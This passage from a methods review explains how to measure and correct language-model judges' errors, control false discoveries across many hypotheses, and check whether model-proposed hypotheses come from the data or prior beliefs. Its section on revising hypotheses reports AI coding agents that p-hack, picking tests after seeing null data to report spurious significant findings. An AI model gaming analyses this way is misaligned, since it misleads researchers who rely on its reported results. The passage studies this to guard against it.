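With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, this correction turns 31% back into 30% and 24% back into 20%. But the researcher has to estimate the error rates separately for each group. In the false luxury pattern example, using the average specificity of 0.85 for both groups would increase the false difference from 8 points to 12. In Fiedler's biology test, a correction with shared error rates moved the estimate from 12.7 to 33 points in the wrong direction.

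The formula also needs enough labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one dataset was calculated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Prediction-powered inference avoids dividing by an uncertain number. In its simplest form, for each group,

corrected rate = judge's rate on all texts + (human rate − judge's rate) on the labelled sample

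For instance, the judge labels 32% of all deceptive reviews as dwelling on luxury. In a random sample of 100, it labels 32 that way and people label 20, so the corrected rate is 32% − 12% = 20%. A refined version, PPI++, gives a worse judge less weight, so with a useless judge the result depends almost entirely on the human labels.

Design-based supervised learning corrects individual texts instead of the total. If people label each text with a known probability *q*, the method uses

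corrected value = judge's answer + (human answer − judge's answer) / *q*

for labelled texts and the judge's answer for the rest. Suppose that people label one review in ten and reject a yes from the judge. Yes counts as 1 and no as 0, so the corrected value is 1 − 10 = −9. One such value stands in for about ten similar errors among the unlabelled reviews. Researchers can use the corrected values in a regression, for example to hold the length of a review fixed. They can also label difficult texts more often, provided that every text has a known chance of selection.

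Correction widens the interval. In the false luxury example, the uncorrected margin was 4.5 points either way, but the interval was centered on the wrong value. The 100 human labels per group alone would give a margin of about 11 points, and adding the judge's answers with the best weighting reduces this to about 9.

Correcting for the judge's errors is harder when a feature is rare. In an example from *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), 13% of postings have a feature and the judge misses it in 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses, and the precision of the correction depends on those few.

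Researchers disagree about how much a model judge adds to human labels. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, report that combining model labels with a small human sample often gives more precise estimates than the human sample alone. In tests by Baumann's team, corrections that combine the two reduced false differences to the intended level but increased the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no model gave a false-positive rate of about 10%. Both findings can be right because the gain depends on how good the judge is. Neither supports skipping the human labels, yet *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that validation was limited and inconsistent in eight leading journals.

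Discarding the answers the judge is unsure about is not a substitute. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found that a model's poorly calibrated confidence can materially change a regression's results.

### Checking a judge without human labels

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (2026), a Federal Reserve working paper by Hansen, proposes a test for texts that have no reliable human labels. The test assumes that a correct label should help a model write something similar to the original text.

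A model first labels a passage, for example as negative in tone. It then writes 100 new passages from that label and a rough description of the original's topic, style and length. A program measures how similar each one is in meaning to the original and averages the scores. To find out what average to expect, the program repeats the comparison many times, each time replacing the original with a passage written from the label. The label fails if the original's average score is lower than those of 95% of these passages.

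The result counts only if the model also gives its own passages the intended label at least 90% of the time and passages written from different labels are not too similar. These two tests can show that labels are too finely divided. On a five-step scale of tone, Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave the label "mostly negative" to only 5% to 7% of the passages it had written to fit that label.

Hansen tried the method on sentences from financial news. Where all the human raters agreed, 82% of the model's labels passed, and 92% matched the human label. Where the raters disagreed more, 68% passed and 65% matched. The model labeled some sentences positive that most raters had labeled neutral, and about half of those labels passed. Hansen suggests that the model detected implications for share prices that the raters had missed.

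The same model labels the passages and writes the new ones, so it can also pass the test by being consistently wrong. Hansen acknowledges that errors in labelling and writing could cancel out, but considers this highly unlikely. Such errors seem more likely to cancel out when they come from the same misunderstanding. For example, a model that confuses praise with luxury would label enthusiastic reviews as luxurious and write enthusiastic reviews when asked for luxurious ones.

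The method is also a poor fit for many hypotheses about texts. It rejects labels that reveal little about a passage's overall character, such as one noting a few extra superlatives in a hotel review. It also doesn't measure sensitivity or specificity, so it can't correct a prevalence difference. Still, if far more labels pass in one group than in the other, the judge's error rates may differ between the groups, and human labels would be worth collecting.

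## Separating a real pattern from chance

Even if the judge labels every review correctly, the difference it finds can be a coincidence. Suppose a proposer reads 15 deceptive and 15 truthful hotel reviews, and 100 features unrelated to deception, such as a mention of the weather, each appear in 20% of all deceptive reviews and 20% of all truthful ones. In a sample this small, about 25 of the 100 features will differ by 20 percentage points or more between the two groups. The proposer is looking for differences, so it will probably describe some of these 25. They will also pass a test on the same 30 reviews, because that is where the proposer found them, but on new reviews the difference will average zero.

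Testing on new reviews removes this bias, but each false hypothesis still has a 1 in 20 chance of passing at the 5% level. If a pipeline proposes *m* false hypotheses and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^*m*

This is 64% for 20 hypotheses and 95% for 60, the number that Zhong and colleagues' system brainstorms.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many false patterns existing methods report when they use language models to look for patterns in other models' behaviour. For example, a method might report that an image model usually draws orange cats when asked for cats in kitchens. The false discovery rate, the expected share of reported patterns that are false, was between 40% and 95%.

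### Splitting the data before proposing

The researcher should set aside some texts at random before giving any to the proposer. The proposer can then use the remaining texts freely. When it has finished, the researcher finalizes the list of hypotheses and the exact questions for the judge, then tests each hypothesis once on the held-out texts.

Duplicate texts can spoil a split by ending up in both parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) used headlines from Upworthy, a website that showed visitors different headlines for the same article to see which drew more clicks. Some headlines appeared in several of these experiments, so assigning whole experiments to one part or the other would still have left some headlines in both. They made sure that no identical headlines appeared in both parts.

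The judge's model and prompt have to stay fixed as well, because changing either one alters the labels themselves. Baumann and colleagues distinguish this from p-hacking, which is trying several analyses and reporting the one that works, and warn that the two risks add up.

If a researcher rewords a hypothesis after it fails on the held-out texts, those texts have influenced the new wording and can't test it fairly. Researchers often prevent this by preregistering, which means committing to the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this doesn't work when a language model does the measuring, because a researcher can run the analysis, look at the result and revise the plan immediately. It proposes preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet. For texts that already exist, a simpler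 precaution is to have a colleague keep the held-out texts until the hypotheses are final.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten hypotheses, each needs a p-value of at most 0.05 / 10 = 0.005. This keeps the chance of accepting even one false hypothesis to 5% or less.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *i* for which

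*p*₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (*i* / *m*) × 0.05

and then accepts every hypothesis up to that rank. Here are both corrections for ten invented p-values:

| Rank | p-value | Passes at 0.05 | Passes Bonferroni (0.005) | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Passes Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | yes | yes | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | yes | yes | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | yes | no | 0.015 | yes |
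| 4 | 0.019 | yes | no | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | yes | no | 0.025 | yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | yes | no | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.090 | no | no | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.270 | no | no | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.520 | no | no | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.810 | no | no | 0.050 | no |

Six hypotheses pass without correction, two with Bonferroni, and five with Benjamini–Hochberg. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the hypothesis with a p-value of 0.017 passes even though it is above its own threshold, because the fifth-smallest p-value is below its threshold.

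Bonferroni makes sense when a single false claim would be a serious problem, and Benjamini–Hochberg when the list is a set of leads for further work. Hypotheses about the same reviews often overlap, as "dwells on luxury" and "uses superlatives" do, so their tests may be related. Bonferroni works however the tests are related, but the standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg covers only independent tests and some kinds of dependence.

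Either way, *m* must include every hypothesis tested, even those the researcher later drops. Researchers sometimes group tests into families and correct each family separately. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which compares how human and model writing vary over time, applies Benjamini–Hochberg to families of 20 text features, with separate families for different models. The researcher should choose the families before seeing any results, since smaller families make the corrected threshold easier to pass.

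### How many texts a test needs

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference. To detect a difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with 80% power at the 5% level, the number of texts needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests raises the 1.96 to 3.02.

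| Rates in the two groups | Tests | Texts needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 1 | 290 |
| 30% and 20% | 20, with Bonferroni | 550 |
| 31% and 24% | 1 | 635 |
| 3% and 2% | 1 | 3,800 |

The third row shows the same pattern as the first, measured by the judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The judge's errors more than double the number of texts needed.

Holding out half of the hotel reviews leaves 400 in each group, which is enough to test one hypothesis about a common feature if the judge is perfect. With 20 hypotheses and a Bonferroni correction, the chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 20% falls to about 60%. Detecting a difference between 3% and 2% would require nearly five times as many reviews as the whole collection has, so researchers often can't confirm patterns in rare features.

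### Held-out tests in HypotheSAEs

Movva and colleagues followed this plan to compare HypotheSAEs, their sparse autoencoder method, with three other methods. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets. The held-out data were 4,400 pairs of headlines, 10,000 restaurant reviews and 12,000 US congressional speeches.

GPT-4o-mini judged whether each hypothesis applied to each held-out text. A regression then predicted the clicks, rating or party from all 20 answers at once. A hypothesis counted as significant if its p-value was below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025.

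| Method | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

The hypotheses that failed may still be true. In a shared regression, each hypothesis has to predict something the others don't, so two similar ones can both miss the threshold.

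Some patterns that passed the significance test are not very informative. Speeches containing "I ask unanimous consent" were 30 percentage points more likely to come from a Republican, probably because Republicans held the majority in that Congress, from 2005 to 2007, and ran its schedule. Speeches about economic growth were only one percentage point more likely to come from a Republican, but with 12,000 speeches, even small differences can be statistically significant.

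HypotheSAEs selects features but tests sentences, so a poor description can waste a good feature. Let *S*(feature) be the difference in the average label between texts with and without the feature, and *S*(sentence) the same for the texts that the sentence describes. Movva and colleagues prove that

*S*(sentence) ≥ *S*(feature) − δ

For rare features, δ is approximately 1 minus the lower of two shares: the share of texts fitting the sentence that also have the feature, and the share of texts with the feature that also fit the sentence. If *S*(feature) is 0.30 and both shares are 90%, the difference for the sentence is at least about 0.20. If both shares are 70%, this lower bound falls to about zero, which is a good reason to test the sentence itself on the held-out texts.

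### Testing thousands of features together

Small studies can't easily set aside half their texts. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, avoids having to set aside so many by testing every feature of an autoencoder trained on other texts. The features existed before the study, so nobody could have chosen them to fit its data, and the researcher can test them on nearly all the texts.

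Testing many features can produce mostly false discoveries. In Carlson's example, 100 of 10,000 features really differ between two groups. Even if tests at the 5% level found all 100, they would also flag about 495 of the other 9,900 by chance, so about 83% of the discoveries would be false.

The Bonferroni correction guards against false discoveries but is stricter than necessary when features overlap. Carlson instead estimates how large the differences would be by chance alone. A program multiplies all of a text's deviations from the average by the same random number, which removes real differences but keeps the relationships between features. It repeats this many times and finds the level that the *k*-th largest difference exceeds only 5% of the time. Accepting only features whose observed differences exceed that level keeps the chance of *k* or more false discoveries to about 5% in large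 samples.

Carlson applied the method to answers from earlier experiments:

| What people explained | Texts | Features | Discoveries with *k* = 1 | Discoveries with *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, after some had read an expert's account | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Inflation, after some had read a news article about it | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Why someone opposed defunding the police | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |

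Bonferroni gave 97 discoveries in the first experiment and 3 in the second. Setting *k* to 5 raises these counts to 162 and 17 but allows up to four false discoveries, which would be at most 2.5% of the first list and 24% of the second. A related guarantee, false discovery exceedance, limits the share of false discoveries directly, for example by allowing at most a 5% chance that more than 10% of the discoveries are false. The list of 162 meets this limit and would still meet it with 13 more discoveries added. In the second experiment, the procedure would return no discoveries.

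These guarantees apply to the features, not their descriptions. Carlson holds out 10% to 20% of the texts to check the descriptions, and highlights descriptions that let a model predict with more than 75% accuracy whether a feature is active. That threshold is weak for rare features, because answering "no" every time would pass it.

### When the proposer sees the results

Some pipelines, such as Sengupta and colleagues' system, revise their hypotheses in a loop. If every round uses the same texts, the pipeline tests its hypotheses on the data that suggested them.

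*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) tested eleven language models on experiments with no real effect. Each model spent ten rounds looking for a way to adjust the analysis and saw the p-value every time. The models reported a false effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, instead of the expected 5%. When they had to fix each analysis before seeing the next batch of data, the rate was 5.4% to 7.9%. Running those same analyses on the complete data and reporting the best one raised the rate to between 8.8% and 12.1%, which shows that the reduction depended on fixing each analysis before seeing the next batch.

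The problem gets worse when the agent can also choose the question. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, asked four agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" in simulated data with no effects. The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. Some agents corrected for multiple tests, but this didn't solve the problem because they chose which tests to count after looking at the data.

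Gunsilius and colleagues propose rerunning the agent on many subsamples of the data to see when it chooses the same analysis again. They calculate

λ = (how often it chooses the analysis when the result looks favourable) / (how often it chooses the analysis overall)

If λ is 1, the results didn't influence the choice. By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is λ × *p*, so with a λ of 2, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5%, but it requires many extra runs and can't account for a researcher who rewrites the prompt after seeing the results.

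### Sequential tests with e-values

Another solution is to let the pipeline keep testing, but on new data each time, and to combine the results as e-values. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if there is no real pattern. It works like a bet against chance that starts with one dollar. If there is no real pattern, the bet doesn't make money on average, so the chance of it ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%.

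*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains that multiplying independent e-values gives another e-value, and that the 5% limit covers the whole sequence of tests. A researcher can therefore check after every batch and stop once the product reaches 20. Stopping at the first ordinary p-value below 0.05 would produce too many false positives.

POPPER, a system by Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, uses this method. One agent designs a test of some consequence of the hypothesis, and another runs it and reports a p-value. The system converts the p-value into an e-value with

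*e* = κ × *p*^(κ − 1)

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. With κ = 0.5, this is 0.5 / √*p*. A p-value of 0.05 gives an e-value of only 2.2, and reaching 20 in a single test takes a p-value of about 0.0006. That is the price of being able to continue.

In one example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use to communicate. The permitted error rate was 10%, so the product had to reach 10.

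| Round | What the agent looked for | p-value | Product of e-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical interactions between the proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Related gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Effects of variants that change the gene's activity | no result | – |
| 4 | Effects of rare variants on immune traits | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

The final product matches the formula if the failed third round counts as 0.5. Without that penalty, the product would be about 61, so the hypothesis passes either way.

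The guarantee depends on three assumptions. If the main hypothesis is false, every consequence that the agent tests must be false too. The agent must design each test without seeing the data that the test will use, so POPPER shows it only table descriptions and earlier results. The decision to stop must depend only on data already used.

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on three sets of hypotheses, using shuffled data to measure false positives. Its false positive rates were 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5%, and it confirmed 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, had false positive rates of 17% to 31%. POPPER can control false positives only if its tests are relevant and its p-values are valid. When the researchers removed the step that checks whether a test is relevant, its false positive rate rose to 30% or more on two of the sets. With the weaker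 model Claude 3.5 Haiku, it reached 78% on one of them.

A pipeline that revises its hypotheses may test "dwells on luxury" in one batch and "mentions a spa" in the next. A high product is then evidence that at least one of the two patterns is real, but it doesn't show which. To confirm the final wording, the researcher has to count only the batches that tested it.

E-values can also limit the false discovery rate across many hypotheses, and unlike Benjamini–Hochberg, they do so however the tests are related. Madras and colleagues had existing methods use half their queries to propose patterns and half to test them. This brought the false discovery rate down to about the 10% target but lost 36% of the true discoveries on average. Their own method, DISCO, finds more because it adjusts for the number of hypotheses actually tested rather than a maximum set in advance. *Improving online FDR procedures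 via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) covers the related case where a scientist or agent keeps adding hypotheses as results come in.

### How reliably agents run the tests themselves

All these corrections need valid p-values, and AI agents increasingly calculate them. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine that tests how well agents do this. For each task, the agent gets a question and a dataset, chooses a statistical method, runs it and reports a p-value and a conclusion. Tasks count as hard if they need a specialised method or contain deliberate data problems, such as extreme values.

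The raw score counts correct conclusions at the 5% level. The strict score also requires a p-value close to the correct one. For instance, if the correct value is 0.03, anything from about 0.008 to 0.05 counts.

| Model | Easy, raw | Easy, strict | Hard, raw | Hard, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

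Fisher-R1 is a much smaller model that Miao and colleagues trained on simulated tasks with known answers, mainly rewarding it for accurate p-values. It did best on the hard tasks but still got a third of the conclusions wrong. In one cancer dataset, GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values but used a linear regression anyway, and those values produced a false finding. A rank-based test would have avoided this. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, so newer models may do better.

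Comparing how often a feature appears in two groups is simpler than most of the hard tasks. A researcher can write the few lines of code in advance so that the agent doesn't choose the method. The code also needs to correct for the number of tests, because every P-Bench task involves a single hypothesis, so even a high score wouldn't show that an agent can make this correction.

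## Does the hypothesis come from the data or from what the model already believed?

A hypothesis can pass a held-out test even if the model didn't get it from the texts. For example, a model could guess that fake hotel reviews contain more superlatives without reading any. To find out whether the texts contributed, a researcher can withhold them or change their labels and see whether the hypotheses get worse.

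### How to run the test

The researcher runs the same proposer several times and changes only what it sees. A judge then applies each set of hypotheses to the same held-out texts, always with the correct labels. (In a placebo run, the researcher shuffles the labels for testing as well.)

Suppose the hypotheses from a normal run classify 69% of held-out reviews correctly, and half of those reviews are deceptive. The other runs should then score roughly as follows:

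| What the proposer sees | If it relies only on the labelled texts | If it relies only on prior beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with true labels | 69% | 69% |
| Task description, no texts | 50% | 69% |
| Texts with random labels | 50% | 69% |
| Texts with flipped labels | 31% | 69% |

The 31% comes from reversing the hypotheses. A proposer that follows the flipped labels would write "Deceptive reviews name local landmarks" instead of "Truthful reviews name local landmarks". The reversed hypothesis classifies every review the opposite way, so it is right exactly where the original was wrong.

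### Hypotheses written without any examples

Liu, Yu and He ran this test on five tasks. Three involve text: the Chicago hotel reviews, unhealthy comments in online conversations, and Reddit jokes that readers did or did not find funny. The other two are recognising pneumonia in chest X-rays and predicting when GPT-4o will misjudge whether an object is in a picture.

They compared three ways of proposing hypotheses. The first is a single prompt with 30 examples. The second adds three rounds of refinement, in which the proposer sees how accurate its earlier hypotheses were. The third is a version of HypoGeniC, which learns from its errors. These are GPT-4o's results, averaged over the five tasks:

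| Method | Best hypothesis, no examples | Best hypothesis, with examples | Average hypothesis, no examples | Average hypothesis, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 68.62% | 68.56% | 62.12% | 62.72% |
| Refinement | 70.38% | 70.20% | 66.76% | 66.68% |
| HypoGeniC | 68.66% | 67.18% | 63.76% | 63.04% |

The examples made almost no difference to the scores. With a single prompt, the best hypothesis from Qwen2-VL-72B scored 64.98% without examples and 63.80% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, which refused the task about objects in pictures, the figures were 64.4% and 64.1%.

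Some of the hypotheses were nearly identical too. With or without reviews to read, GPT-4o proposed that truthful reviews "mention both positive and negative aspects of the stay".

The judge could have produced this result by itself. It was prompted to decide whether a review was truthful, so it could have used its own assumptions about lying instead of the hypothesis, which would make all hypotheses score alike. Liu, Yu and He therefore repeated the test, prompting the judge to decide only whether the text matched the pattern. The best hypotheses scored 66.9% without examples and 66.0% with them, so the judge's assumptions don't explain the result.

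The study could still have missed small effects in individual tasks. The hotel test used 500 reviews, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. With a single prompt, the average hotel hypothesis scored 57.0% without example reviews and 59.7% with them, so the examples may have helped a little.

### What happened when the labels were wrong

Liu, Yu and He flipped the labels in two prompt formats. One listed the examples under a heading for each group, and the other gave each example followed by its label.

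| What GPT-4o saw | Best hypothesis | Average hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 68.62% | 62.12% |
| Grouped examples, correct labels | 68.56% | 62.72% |
| Grouped examples, flipped labels | 65.15% | 59.96% |
| Individually labelled examples, correct labels | 67.88% | 62.78% |
| Individually labelled examples, flipped labels | 67.49% | 61.90% |

If GPT-4o had fully followed the flipped labels, the average hypothesis would have fallen from about 63% to about 37%. The actual drops are what we would expect if about one hypothesis in nine had reversed in the grouped format and about one in thirty in the other. These estimates assume that the judge applied reversed hypotheses faithfully, which it may not have, and the results with the neutral judge prompt cover only correct labels.

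Random labels, or examples from only one group, mostly changed accuracy by less than three points compared with no examples.

In a smaller experiment, Liu, Yu and He gave GPT-4o six texts labeled as positive in tone and asked for a hypothesis and the texts that supported it. Even when five of the six were actually negative, the model tended to cite only the positive one.

Ignoring flipped labels can be sensible, because someone who sees 15 insulting comments labelled "healthy" might conclude that the labels are the wrong way round. The flipped-label run therefore tests whether data can override a belief, which is harder than adding to it. The run without examples is better evidence about where hypotheses normally come from.

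Hotel reviews were the exception. Flipping the labels in the grouped format lowered accuracy by about 4.5 points compared with giving no examples. When the judge used all the hypotheses together, flipping the labels changed nearly half of its predictions for hotel reviews but few in the other four tasks. GPT-4o's hypotheses about hotel reviews depended on the labels much more than the drop in accuracy suggests.

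This is possible because two sets of hypotheses can be equally accurate and still disagree. If each set predicts 60% of the reviews correctly and they make their mistakes on different reviews, they disagree on 80%. A researcher who runs this test should therefore compare the hypotheses' predictions and wording as well as their scores.

### Which hypotheses people preferred

Liu, Yu and He also asked nine people to compare pairs of hypotheses about the hotel reviews, the jokes and the unhealthy comments. In each pair, one hypothesis came from a run with examples and the other from a run without them. The raters most often chose the one written without examples, though the preference was slight and varied by task.

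The raters saw only a few sample texts, so they were mostly judging how convincing each hypothesis sounded. A language model that rated the hypotheses from 1 to 5 also gave those written without examples slightly higher scores for helpfulness (4.01 against 3.95) and novelty (2.67 against 2.45). The novelty result is more surprising, because people usually show a model data to get ideas it wouldn't have had otherwise.

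### The data still helped to choose

The hypotheses written without examples still benefited from data. With a single prompt, they averaged 62.12% accuracy, while the best of each five averaged 68.62%, and identifying the best one requires labelled texts. In the refinement runs without examples, the proposer saw only its own hypotheses and their accuracy on labelled texts. This feedback raised the average to 66.76%.

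In these tasks, GPT-4o could produce enough good hypotheses without the labelled texts, which were useful mainly for finding out which hypotheses were right. High accuracy on held-out data confirms that a hypothesis has support, but a model that never saw the texts could have written the same hypothesis.

### HypoBench found the opposite

In the latest version of HypoBench, from February 2026, hypotheses based on data clearly beat those written from the task description alone. Besides the hotel reviews, the benchmark's seven real-world tasks include predicting which headline gets more clicks and distinguishing stories written by people from stories written by AI. The table gives average accuracy on new texts from the same sources and on texts from other sources or periods, such as hotel reviews from other cities.

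| Model | Test texts | No data | Single prompt with data | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Same sources | 61.4% | 62.4% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Other sources | 62.4% | 66.1% | 71.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Same sources | 61.8% | 72.6% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Other sources | 63.4% | 74.5% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Same sources | 62.4% | 67.1% | 72.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Other sources | 62.8% | 68.2% | 72.3% |
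| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | Same sources | 61.6% | 61.2% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | Other sources | 62.9% | 61.6% | 70.0% |

HypoGeniC's hypotheses scored 5 to 14 points higher than hypotheses written without data. But in the study by Liu, Yu and He, giving examples to HypoGeniC lowered the score of its best hypothesis by 1.5 points. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

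One is that Liu, Yu and He still ranked HypoGeniC's hypotheses by their performance on labelled texts when they ran it without examples. HypoBench's hypotheses without data were not ranked this way, so its comparison combines the benefits of reading texts and of selection. In Liu, Yu and He's study, selection and feedback added roughly four to seven points, which could account for much of the gain for GPT-4o-mini.

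But selection can't explain all of the gain from data, because a single prompt with no feedback loop still gained about 11 points with Qwen and about 5 with Llama. It gained only 1 to 4 points with GPT-4o-mini and lost slightly with the DeepSeek model, so some models seem to use examples much better than others. Liu, Yu and He tested a different Qwen model, built for images as well as text, and it did no better with examples than without them.

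The two studies also share only one task, the hotel reviews. For some of Liu, Yu and He's tasks, a model hardly needs data. For example, GPT-4o proposed that comments containing personal attacks are more likely to be unhealthy, which is close to a definition. Guessing in advance how one model's stories differ from people's is much harder. HypoBench averages its results over all seven tasks, so they don't show whether the two studies disagree about the hotel reviews.

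HypoBench also gave HypoGeniC 200 training examples and kept up to 20 hypotheses, compared with 50 examples and 5 hypotheses in the other study. A longer list has room for a few unexpected patterns as well as the obvious ones.

A fair comparison on HypoBench's tasks would select hypotheses written without data in the same way as those written from data. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that the texts' usefulness depends on the task and the model, and that researchers need to run the comparison on their own data.

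HypoBench also tested hypotheses based on summaries of published research. On texts from other sources, these scored between 59.3% and 62.5%, no better than the models' own ideas, perhaps because the models had already learned much of that research.

*HypoForge* (2026) scores hypotheses against a list of reference hypotheses instead of testing them on texts. A plain prompt without worked examples had a hit rate of 51.6%, compared with 47.2% for HypoGeniC and 20.8% for HypotheSAEs. This is weak evidence that the plain prompt finds more real patterns. If a model can guess the reference hypotheses from its training, it can score well by relying on prior beliefs.

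### Do newer models pay more attention to data?

The models that these two studies compared on real tasks date from 2024 and January 2025. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the flipped-label test on texts with models from 2026. The closest study is *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026), which used numerical results instead of texts.

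The hypotheses concern two public tables of machine-learning results. NAS-Bench-201 covers designs of small neural networks, and HPOBench covers training settings. A typical hypothesis is that changing one part of a network helps more when another part is present. A program can check each hypothesis against the complete table.

GPT-6 Astra designed 100 small experiments, read the results and proposed ten hypotheses. In control runs, it saw the same experiments with the results shuffled or withheld. The shares of true hypotheses, calculated from the ratios that Yang and Shi report, were approximately:

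| What GPT-6 Astra saw | NAS-Bench-201 | HPOBench |
|---|---|---|
| Real results | 50% | 95% |
| Shuffled results | 19% | 58% |
| No results | 69% | 90% |

Random labels barely affected GPT-4o, but shuffled results misled GPT-6 Astra badly. It clearly used the data, even when the data were meaningless.

On NAS-Bench-201, even the real results lowered the share of true hypotheses. Each experiment changed one part of one network, and what happened there often didn't hold for other networks. But the true hypotheses were less predictable. Yang and Shi measure this with

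*R* = sum of (*T* − π) over all hypotheses in a run

where *T* is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one, and π is the probability that a panel of other models gave it, after calibration. A true hypothesis that the panel considered 90% likely adds only 0.1, while one that it considered 20% likely adds 0.8. A false one subtracts its π. GPT-6 Astra's *R* was about 0.9 higher with real results than with none on both tables.

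On HPOBench, however, asking the model once for 40 hypotheses, without showing it any results, worked about as well as using the experiments and took only two thirds as many tokens.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 relied too heavily on its experiments. On NAS-Bench-201, 79% of its hypotheses were true before it had experimental results, but only 45% were true afterward. In 37% of its hypotheses, the results favored the direction that Sonnet had rated less likely beforehand, and only 24% of these hypotheses were true. When the results agreed with its earlier rating, 56% were true. For Claude Opus 5.5, the results conflicted with the earlier rating in only 5% of hypotheses.

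A model proposing hypotheses about hotel reviews could make the same mistake by treating a coincidence in 30 reviews as a general pattern. But a model may treat results it asked for differently from labelled texts it is given in a prompt, so it is unclear how far these findings apply to text.

### Leakage

Yang and Shi can't rule out that the models were trained on the two tables or on papers about them. Without seeing any experiments, GPT-6 Astra would rate a randomly chosen true hypothesis above a randomly chosen false one more than 90% of the time.

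This problem is called leakage, and the hotel reviews are an obvious candidate for it. They have been public for years, along with papers that describe how the deceptive ones differ. A model that proposes hypotheses without being shown any reviews may be repeating a finding about these same reviews. The test without examples can't distinguish such a finding from a general belief about liars.

Leakage can also undermine held-out tests. Suppose a model learned from a paper by Ott's group that deceptive reviews use "I" more often, and a researcher tests this on 400 reviews from the collection that the group studied. Although those reviews weren't in the model's prompt, they helped to suggest the hypothesis. A pattern that was only a coincidence in that collection could therefore pass the test, so an independent test needs new reviews.

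Ludwig and colleagues treat hypothesis generation as a kind of prediction, which mainly requires that there be no leakage. If there is leakage, a model can look more inventive than it is. For instance, economists have used people's distance from a college to study the returns to education. A model that suggests this method may be repeating it from its training data.

To describe the bias, they compare two probabilities for each text:

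leakage term = P(text was in the training data, given that it is in the researcher's sample) / P(text was in the training data) − 1

Suppose a hotel review has a 30% chance of being in the training data, but a 90% chance if it belongs to a well-known public collection. The term is then 0.9 / 0.3 − 1 = 2. If the model also does better on texts it has seen, its performance on the collection overstates how well it would do on other reviews. There is no bias if the term is zero or unrelated to how well the model does.

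To look for leakage, Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress. It completed 344 of them word for word. When they told it to ignore anything it had learned after the bill's introduction, it still completed 330. With 10,000 financial headlines, a similar instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73, so such instructions do not solve the problem.

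Researchers can run this check on their own texts, but a model that fails to complete them may still have seen them. High accuracy is not a reliable sign that a model has seen the texts. GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House 91.2% of the time, but only 7.4% of the bills passed, so always predicting failure would have been right 92.6% of the time.

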